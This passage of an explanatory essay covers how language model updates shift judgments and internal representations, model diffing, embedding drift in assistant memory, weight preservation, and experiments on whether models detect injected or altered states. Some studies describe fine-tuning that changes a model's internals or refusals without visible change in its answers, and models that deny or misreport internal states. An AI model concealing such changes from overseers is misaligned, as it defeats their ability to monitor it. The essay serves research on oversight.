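Researchers have measured changes of application between versions since 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the three found large changes on several tasks. They also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when they repeated a question, and the rates were 2.8 per cent for one model and 7.0 per cent for the other. These rates provide a baseline, as the furniture buyer's second sorting did in 2016.

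*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the largest recent differences. Guo had twenty models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference before the conference had made its decisions. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than for Opus 4.6, released that February. The share fell by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini on 60 papers. In a smaller sample of 22 papers that both Opus versions reviewed, 15 were rated worth accepting by Opus 4.6 but not by 5.5, and none the other way around. When Guo ran either version a second time, only one paper's rating changed between worth accepting and not.

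Guo then told both versions that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of submissions. Opus 5.5 still accepted 12 per cent of the sample, while Opus 4.6's acceptance rate rose from 82 to 92 per cent, so the gap grew.

Much of this looks like a change in the cut-off, as with the buyer. On another 57 papers the two versions ranked the papers in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.73), although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. But the later version also finds more to criticise. Guo removed the ratings from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining critiques. Replacing the earlier critiques with the later ones lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points on average. The drop was still 24 percentage points after the critiques were rewritten to remove evaluative language but keep every technical point. The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed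 a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 from Opus 4.6. So the two versions differ in what they report about a paper as well as in how good it has to be for them to accept it, much as a new screen might have made the seats look wider to the buyer.

An update can make a language model score more strictly or more leniently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates in models that score school essays and found that strictness changed in all five, with no consistent direction even within one family of models. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three openly available models score research proposals, keeping everything but the weights fixed. The newer Qwen model was more lenient, while the newer Gemma model was stricter on specially constructed test proposals but not clearly so on ordinary ones.

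The newer Mistral model gave 93 per cent of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote different comments on each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. Its scores mostly no longer reflected the defects it found. The same model still told good computer code from bad, so a test on code alone would have missed the fault.

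A model can also change in ways its answers don't show. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With up to three quarters of it harmful, the model's answers to test questions were no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice alone, but readings of its internal activity had shifted steadily. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted too. Kaplan used two small models and caused the changes on purpose, so this may not be typical of commercial updates, but anyone re-testing an updated model on old cases should do so with the reasoning both on and off.

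### Features before and after fine-tuning

Kaplan's internal readings tracked a few traits chosen in advance. *Model diffing* is a broader search for whatever fine-tuning has changed inside a model. At each layer, a model represents text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can approximate that list as a sum of *features*, directions that tend to be active when the text involves something recognisable, such as a joke or a request for a summary. A *crosscoder* learns one set of features for two models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction shrinks to zero in the old model, the feature seems to exist only in the new one.

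Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after the training that made it a chat assistant. A standard crosscoder identified 3,176 features as belonging to the chat model alone, but most of these apparently new concepts were also in the base model. The usual method of training a crosscoder penalises long directions, so the crosscoder can miss a feature that is weak in the base model. It can also list one shared feature twice, once for each model.

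A crosscoder trained by a different method largely avoided both errors. Among the features it found only in the chat model, one was active when a user stated something false and another when a user asked for harmful instructions. A third was active for a remark about disliking French people but not for a question about building a bomb. Minder and colleagues closed 59 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole answers by substituting the chat model's features into the base model's activity. The activity that the crosscoder failed to capture made at least as much difference, so the features they could name are only part of what the training changed.

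The most useful result for separating a change of code from a change of application concerns 109 pairs of features, one from each model, that pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts. Minder and colleagues suggest that the models encode some concepts in the same way but use them differently. If so, training changed the application but not the code. The pairs come from the flawed crosscoder, which tends to list shared features twice. That explains why the pairs exist, but it doesn't obviously explain why so many are active on different texts. Minder and colleagues also admit that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different things. This returns us to Åsa Wikforss's question about arthritis, because it may be unclear whether a model has a new concept or a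 new use for an old one.

Other work suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what is already in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier studies to that effect, and Kaplan reports a 2026 finding by Galichin and colleagues that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing features and does not create new ones. The tools may bias results toward this conclusion, since *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes after narrow training.

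*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reads the fine-tuned model with a dictionary learned from the original one. The dictionary stays fixed, so any difference in its readings must come from the model. But if the fine-tuned model represented old content in a new direction, the dictionary could show that content as missing.

An update may also replace a model with one that shares none of its training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to such pairs. It compares, for example, a Llama model from Meta with a Qwen model from Alibaba, using 100 million matched samples of their activity. All these comparisons require access to both models' internals, and a deployed assistant ordinarily has access to neither.

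### A vector saved by an old encoder

A change of internal code does no harm unless something saved in the old code is still in use. Many assistants find their notes with an *encoder*, a model that turns texts into vectors so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the software encodes it and fetches the note whose stored vector is most similar.

Suppose Dana's memory file holds two notes and each vector has only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or more). To measure how similar two vectors are, the software multiplies their first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together, and adds the results. The old encoder used the first number for health and the second for travel. The new one swaps them. In October, Dana asks whether there are any medicines she should avoid. The old encoder would have turned her question into (0.8, 0.2), but the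 new one turns it into (0.2, 0.8).

| Note | Vector saved in March | Similarity to the question, old encoder | Similarity to the question, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Prefers a window seat | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The assistant fetches the note about the window seat and tells Dana that it has nothing on file about medicines. The best match scores 0.74, as it would have before the update, so the software has no sign of an error.

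Each encoder works correctly on its own. If the new one re-encoded the notes, the allergy note would become (0.1, 0.9) and the window seat note (0.9, 0.1), and the allergy note would again rank first with a score of 0.74. The two encoders treat the same texts as similar and differ only in what each number represents. Real encoders differ in other ways too, including which texts they treat as similar. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) warns that vectors from different versions of one encoder can't be mixed in a single database. The database will normally reject new vectors if their length differs from that of the old ones, so the silent failure happens when the lengths match.

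The simplest repair is to encode every note again. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* gives a price of 2 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) for a small OpenAI encoder, so Dana could re-encode 10,000 notes of 100 tokens each for 2 cents. The repair is much harder for a large company. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that moving to a new version can take months or even quarters, because other models depend on the old vectors and need retraining.

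*Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes a repair that takes less computation, which is to translate each new question into the old code. The translator learns from a sample of texts for which both encoders' vectors are available. In Dana's case it would learn to swap the two numbers. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), such an adapter finds 95 to 99 per cent of what full re-encoding would, but only postpones the re-encoding. If the developer had stored the vectors but deleted the notes, re-encoding would be impossible, and the translator would have no examples to learn from unless the old encoder was still available.

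### Keeping the request

A note in plain English stays readable after a change of code, but it may mislead after a change of application. Suppose that in March Dana asked which household cleaners she must never mix. The old version treated this as a request for dangerous information, refused, and saved the note "the user asked for something harmful". The September version would have answered the question as ordinary safety advice. But it has only the note, and it interprets "harmful" by its own standard, so it concludes that Dana asked for something it would also refuse. It may then respond more cautiously when she asks about bleach, and nothing in the file contradicts its interpretation.

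If the old version had saved the question itself, the new one could judge it again and see that it was innocent. If the old version had also saved its verdict, the file would contain a labelled case like the furniture buyer's, and a collection of such cases could show that the standard had changed.

Zhang and Yang explain when a formula can correct old verdicts, for instance by discounting them because the old version was too strict. If the new version scores everything somewhat higher but keeps the same order, the old scores can be converted. If the order has changed, two proposals with the same old score may get different new scores. No formula applied to the old score can separate them, so someone has to score the proposals again. In their three updates, between 37 and 59 per cent of the top-rated proposals changed, though part of that turnover will be ordinary inconsistency. A bare "harmful"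 is even less informative than a score, since it applies equally to Dana's question about cleaners and a question about building a bomb.

A fuller description is better than a verdict, but it can't replace the original. When Guo's two Opus versions rated the same critiques of 22 papers without seeing the papers, the later version's acceptance rate was 17 points higher than the earlier one's. When they could also see the papers, it was 14 points lower. The later version's response to a description was therefore a poor guide to how it would judge the thing described.

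The new version also reads the request with its own concepts, but the meanings of "cleaners" and "mix" are unlikely to have shifted together with the model's standard of harm, just as "in at last" had not shifted along with the teacher's "outstanding". Saving the date, the model version and the instruction text in force would also help. Guo found that replacing the standard instruction text with a single line cut Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82 to 57 per cent, so a refusal in March may have been due more to an operator's instructions than to the weights. Keeping every request creates a privacy problem, because people tell assistants things they would not want on file.

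### Old weights and retirement interviews

The fullest record of an earlier model is its weights, since a developer can run them again. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*).

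A developer that still has the old weights can check at any time how the old model classifies new borderline cases, whereas the furniture buyer had only the photographs she took in 2016. The developer can also recompute the old model's internal activity on any surviving transcript and compare the features of the two versions.

The weights do not include the instruction text or the rest of the software, so a developer that wants the old behaviour back has to preserve those separately. An updated assistant cannot consult its predecessor unless someone runs the older model. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It is also exploring whether to keep selected models available after retirement, an idea it describes as more speculative.

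Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement, but its answers included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then partly acted on both requests. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Its stated reasons for concern about retiring models are the loss to users and research, and possible risks to safety and model welfare.

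The interviews were not designed to detect conceptual change and are not well suited to it. They cover a model's view of its own retirement, and a later version will interpret words such as "prefer" in the transcript using whatever concepts it has by then. An interviewer could also ask the model to sort a few hundred borderline requests, though researchers can do this later if the weights are kept.

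## Whether language models can tell that they have been altered

A developer that has kept an old model's weights can run the old and new models and compare them. The updated model has only its current state and any notes that survived the update. Researchers have been testing since 2025 whether a model can tell from its current state that someone has altered it.

A woman who hears a rattle as she drives away in a hire car can tell that something is wrong, and she may recognise the sound of a loose exhaust. But she has never driven the car before, so she can't tell whether it rattled last week. Similarly, a model might be capable of *detection* (registering that something about its present state is off) and *identification* (reporting what it is) without being capable of *comparison* (reporting how its present state differs from before). Most of the experiments test detection, several also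 test identification, and only a few come close to testing comparison.

### Adding a concept to a model's activity

In *concept injection*, researchers add the pattern that stands for a chosen concept to a model's internal activity and test whether the model reports it. Lindsey tried this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activity at one layer just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activity for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v. While the model processed a later question, Lindsey added αv to its activity at that layer, where α sets the strength of the injection.

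Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Without the requirement to report first, a model could have inferred the injection from what it had already written about the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the released Claude models never claimed to detect anything.

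How often a model reports an injected thought when there is none matters as much as how often it detects a real one. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran a similar test on Google's Gemma 3 27B before its training as a chat assistant. The model reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42 per cent of trials without one, so its answers did not show whether a thought had been injected. Injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and it did not say yes more often.

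Opus 4.1 still failed on most trials. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that version, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept. This version is closer to the situation of an updated assistant, which may not be told that there is anything to look for.

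Lindsey's score combines detection with identification. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injecting 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent answers but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. It never reported an injection in 30 trials without one.

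Its 4,733 wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept, and 75 per cent of them were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", but at only 21 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but cannot tell what it is, so they guess. On this account, a model guesses correctly when the injected concept is still pushing it towards the right word.

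Two further experiments support their conclusion. In one, they replaced the model's earlier reply, normally "Ok", with the concept word, such as "Bread". This improved identification by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen but detection by no more than 11. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, and it named the concept far less often. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and identification depend on largely different parts of the model. They traced detection to features that normally promote the answer "no". When an injection disturbs the model's activity, other features switch these off.

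Lederman and Mahowald's controls suggest that a model can answer "yes" without having detected an injection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where its answers to the two questions differed, under injection it said in 29 per cent of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it made either false claim, so it seems to have detected some injections at that layer, but far fewer than it reported.

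### Reading a trace of an earlier state

A model can compare itself with an earlier state only if it has a record of that state. It has one within a single conversation, because it stores intermediate results for every word it reads. Later steps can use these results without computing them again.

Lindsey tested whether Claude uses such traces to recognise its own words. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he injected "bread" into its activity while it read the original sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced reply, did not have this effect.

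So the model's answer depended on its state before the reply as well as on the visible text. The experiment also shows that a false record can mislead the model, because after experimenters tampered with the trace, it claimed an intention it had never had. On a less generous reading, the injection merely made "bread" seem a natural thing to say after that sentence. Even then, the model based its conclusion about the past on a stored internal state.

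In a related test, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, and asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. Opus 4.1 could often do both, so the injected word had not simply replaced what it read. This tests identification, since the question presupposes that there is a word to report.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a model can consult its own records. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a fixed first exchange. Then they removed the injection and asked the model whether the earlier message had contained an injected thought. The text was the same with or without the injection, and the injection was off when the model answered, so only the stored results from the first exchange could reveal it.

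When asked a plain question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explained how earlier internal states can reach later computation and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent after an injection but only to 0.8 per cent without one, so the document made the model much more sensitive to injections with little increase in false positives. The document does not help every model, since it reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75 to 38 per cent.

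Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also estimated how likely the model was to answer "yes" at each layer. After an injection, "yes" became very likely near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply just before the output. The model therefore carried information about the injection even though it usually answered "no". In a separate test with nine possible concepts, predictions read from the inner layers were correct almost every time for "programming", but never for "cats" or "bread".

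Another of their prompts, more relevant to updates, falsely told the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept. With the explanatory document, the model then distinguished altered from unaltered trials with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent when the prompt correctly described an injection. Answering "yes" to "Did someone fine-tune you?" on an altered trial counted as correct, even though nobody had changed the model's weights. The model had detected a disturbance but accepted the prompt's false explanation of it.

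This record would also not normally survive an update. If someone saved it, the updated model would read it with changed weights, whereas in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment an intact model read an altered trace.

### Noise, sham runs and planted hints

Injecting a concept into a model makes it more likely to talk about that concept, which complicates any test of self-knowledge. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using alterations that have no meaning. They either added random noise to the model's activations on a sentence or applied *dropout*, which sets a random subset of the activations to zero and scales up the rest. They tested eight open models with between 8 and 36 billion weights.

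When one of two sentences was altered and the prompt asked which, every model reached about 80 per cent accuracy or better once the alteration was strong enough, and most reached 100 per cent. The models could still say correctly which sentence was about animals, so they weren't simply picking the altered one. When asked whether a single unaltered sentence had been altered, no model said yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time. When the sentence was altered with the strongest noise that left them able to answer simple questions, most models said yes at least 95.9 per cent of the time. With the strongest dropout, most said yes at least 66 per cent of the time.

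Identification was harder here too. Two Qwen models became better at telling noise from dropout as the alteration grew stronger. They could do this when the labels were "masking" and "jitter", but not when the labels were pairs unrelated to the alterations, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", which suggests that the words' meanings helped. Most of the other models could learn the difference only from labelled examples in the prompt.

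In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about detection. He altered the activity of eight open models, with 0.5 billion to 15 billion weights, while they answered ordinary benchmark questions, and asked the models whether their computation had changed. For each altered run he made a matching sham run, in which he asked the same thing but altered nothing. The models' reports ranked a random altered run above a random sham run 50.07 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

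In the two models that Ferrara studied most closely, the model's internal activity contained information about whether it had been altered. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on that activity, distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer about its computation on every usable trial, but stated lower confidence in that answer when Ferrara had altered the model.

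*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model could answer correctly in Lindsey's experiment by detecting only that something is unusual, because the model's activity is unusual only when someone has interfered with it. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt steered the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activity directly. Four open models often reported these as injections, even after instructions explaining the difference between prompting and injection.

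They also argue that accuracy alone can't show that a model represents its own states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its total activity passed a threshold could be highly reliable without monitoring anything as its own state. This is a fair objection to calling these results introspection in a demanding sense. It matters less to someone who only wants a warning, since a smoke alarm is useful without any concept of fire. But the trials with steering prompts are a problem for that use too, because people would soon ignore an assistant that reports tampering whenever a user writes something odd.

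### One small model, three results

The results look less contradictory side by side, though the figures are not strictly comparable. Lindsey also required the model to identify the right concept, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured probabilities rather than written answers.

| Experiment | Model | Reports after an alteration | Reports without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, injected concept | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
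| Lederman and Mahowald, injected concept | Qwen3-235B | 4 to 54%, depending on layer | 0 of 30 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, concept in an earlier message | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3%, or 39.9% with the document | 0.2%, or 0.8% with the document |
| Fornasiere and colleagues, strongest noise in one sentence | eight models, 8 to 36 billion weights | at least 95.9% for most | at most 12.6% |
| Ferrara, several kinds of alteration | eight models, 0.5 to 15 billion weights | about as often as without one | about as often as with one |

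Model size may partly explain the different results, since Ferrara tested no model above 15 billion weights. It can't fully explain them, because three of the studies tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B and still got different results. The model did no better than chance in Ferrara's study but could pick out the altered sentence in Fornasiere and colleagues'. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports both outcomes. At its best setting, the model chose the altered sentence out of five about 88 per cent of the time. Its yes-or-no answers about whether there had been an injection were uninformative, because an injection increased its tendency to say yes just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

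The results therefore depend heavily on how the question is asked. A general tendency to say yes or no doesn't help a model choose between sentences, but it can distort answers to a yes-or-no question. Hahami and colleagues found such a bias in small models, and chat assistants have the opposite one. When Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma 3 27B the internal direction associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Their explanation is that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. This would also be consistent with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' finding that the "yes" disappeared in the last few layers.

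The required answer format may also affect detection. Ferrara instructed the models to answer only in a fixed data format. When Macar and colleagues required a rigid format, detection dropped sharply in Gemma, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. Nobody has shown that this explains Ferrara's result, but his test would be worth repeating with freer answers.

Detection can also depend heavily on which layer is altered. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered. It answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time when they altered the activity at the first layer, but only 37.7 per cent when they made an alteration of the same relative strength six layers later. Lindsey reported results for the layer and strength that worked best, whereas Ferrara pooled results over many settings. Pooling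 could hide a modest ability confined to a few settings, although Ferrara found no sign of one when he broke the results down by layer and type of alteration.

These successes are not necessarily very deep. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the model's activity just before it answered. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The architecture itself therefore carries traces of a disturbance forward to the point where the model answers. A trained model that picks up such a trace has used information about its own activity, but it need not have any wider access to how it works. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that reports of whether and where a disturbance occurred involve more than a direct link from the disturbance to a label.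 It rules out one shortcut, inferring what happened from text the model has already written, by scoring only the first piece of the answer.

An update is harder to detect than any of these alterations. In the experiments, researchers disturb some of the model's activity and leave its weights alone, so the disturbed part stands out from the sentences around it, or from what the model would normally do with the prompt. When the September version of Dana's assistant reads her transcript from March, all its activity is what its own weights produce from that text, so nothing need stand out, even if the March version would have computed something very different.

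### Describing a disposition and describing a change

Models can nevertheless report some lasting effects of training. Lindsey describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When the researchers asked such a model how it would choose between two lotteries, it answered that it was risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision. The models could then state those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

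These reports correctly describe a lasting feature of the model, and the model can't be copying them from its prompt. But a model that had been risk-seeking from the start would also be right to call itself risk-seeking. The reports therefore show, at most, that a model knows its present disposition. Similarly, the furniture buyer might correctly say in 2026 that she calls a seat 130 centimetres wide a sofa, without knowing that she used to refuse to call it one.

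Asking the fine-tuned model whether it has changed would not be enough to show that it knows. If it says that it used to be more cautious, it may have learned from ordinary text that assistants are usually cautious and inferred that it had been trained to take risks. That inference would be sensible and often correct, but the model that had always been risk-seeking could make it too, and would be wrong. To test for knowledge of a change, researchers would need to ask models with the same present disposition but different histories, and see whether their answers matched their histories.

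A fine-tuned model's position is therefore similar but not identical to that of Nora, who lacked comparative knowledge when she asked whether "water" still meant the same to her. Nora's internal state was the same as if she had never moved, so looking inwards could not have helped her. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and its weights may contain clues to what they were before. But the model ordinarily has no earlier version of itself for comparison, and it would have to recognise a clue as a sign of change rather than as part of how it is.

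Training can make models better at detection. Hahami and colleagues altered one of ten sentences inside a small Llama model and trained the model to identify which one. Averaged over many layers and strengths, its accuracy rose from 9.6 per cent, roughly chance, to 60.6 per cent. Two larger models improved less, from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent and from 16.8 to 28.3 per cent. Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to a different task, judging which of two injections was stronger. Some settings gave perfect scores on that task, but the small model's average rose from 30.2 to only 52.2 per cent, where guessing gives 50, so the evidence for a general skill is weak.

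Ferrara used similar training to check his own method. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations along 400 directions, then tested it on 100 new ones. It correctly reported all 100 and gave no false alarms in 100 sham runs, so his test could register detection when it occurred. In both studies the models learned to report a disturbance in their current activity, but not to say what they were like before the training, which had also altered them.

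*Introspection adapters* come closer to having a model compare its behaviour before and after a change. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train and attach to a model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier teams fine-tuned models into chosen behaviours, then trained adapters that made the models describe those behaviours. A training question might be how the model's behaviour changed after fine-tuning, and the right answer might be that it became more likely to agree with the user.

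Yoshida and colleagues wanted reports of changes that nobody had intended. A company might fine-tune a model on ordinary customer-service dialogues and accidentally make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public library and gave 1,523 prompts in 13 categories of harm to each model and its original. Another model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. The change in a category was the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original's. The researchers trained adapters to describe these changes, and report that the adapters also worked to some extent on models and categories left out of the training.

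These models are asked a comparative question, but an adapter might answer it without comparing anything. Suppose the original model averages 1.8 on requests about cybercrime, and every model in the training set descends from it. One descendant averages 2.6, a change of +0.8, and another averages 1.5, a change of −0.3. An adapter that could estimate a model's current average would only have to learn the number 1.8 to get every change right. Similarly, a doctor who knows the normal range for blood pressure might tell a new patient with a high reading that hers has gone up. He would be right about most such patients, even with no record of their earlier readings.

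The success on new categories counts somewhat against this explanation, since an adapter could not have learned the original model's score for a category that was not in its training data, though it might have estimated the score from similar categories. Yoshida and colleagues' own design offers a better way to make the comparison. Their adapter works with fine-tuning that leaves the original weights in place and adds its changes alongside. At each layer, it receives the output of the original weights and the contribution of the fine-tuning as separate inputs, and it generally gave better reports than the standard kind. Part of the old model thus remains inside the new one as a record, though an imperfect one, because fine-tuning at earlier layers changes the input to later layers, and the original weights there no longer compute quite what they would have before.

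This depends on being able to tell the old weights from the new. If the developer merges the two, or replaces the model with a separately trained one, the adapter has no such record. The adapter also learned what counts as a change from researchers who tested both versions. Whether the model or the adapter then knows about the change resembles the question about Otto and his notebook. For a developer, it is more useful to know how often the reports are right for models whose history is known from other sources.

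### "I still value this"

People may want to use a model's statements about itself as evidence about its welfare or preferences. Suppose that in March Dana's assistant said it valued being frank with her, and the September version reads this in the transcript and says, "I still value this." The word "still" makes this a claim about both versions. It is true only if the March version valued frankness and the September version values the same thing.

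The September version might be right about its own disposition, as Betley and colleagues' models were about theirs. But it can judge the March version's disposition only from the transcript, which it reads with its own concepts. Perhaps the March version thought being frank meant telling Dana that her business plan would fail, whereas the September version thinks mentioning "some risks" is frank enough. Both would endorse the sentence "I value being frank with Dana", so their agreement wouldn't reveal the change. The same could happen if a later model endorsed what its predecessor said in one of Anthropic's retirement interviews.

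A new version's denial would be no more reliable as evidence. Macar and colleagues changed how often a model reported injections by removing its tendency to refuse, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did so by adding a document to the prompt. So a model may deny something about itself that it would report under other conditions. An update may change what a model will say about its preferences without changing the preferences, so that one version says it has none and the next says it has several. An update may also change the preferences while the model's statements about them stay the same, especially if the developer trains each version to describe itself in the same terms.

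A developer could measure how strongly the statement supports continuity. It might fine-tune 50 copies of the March version to be less frank and another 50 on unrelated text, check from their behaviour that the training had worked, and ask all of them whether they still valued frankness as much as before. If 46 of the less frank copies and 47 of the others said yes, the answer would be almost useless as evidence of continuity. If only 5 of the less frank copies said yes, compared with 47 of the others, the answer would deserve some weight, at least for changes of that kind.

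With the old weights, the developer can also give both versions the same choices without asking either to describe itself. It could have each version reply to 200 people with weak business plans, some of whom would clearly prefer praise, and count how many replies call the plan weak. Repeating the test on the March version would show how much its own replies vary. If the September version calls the plans weak much less often than that variation would explain, the two versions differ in how frank they are, even if both describe themselves as valuing frankness.
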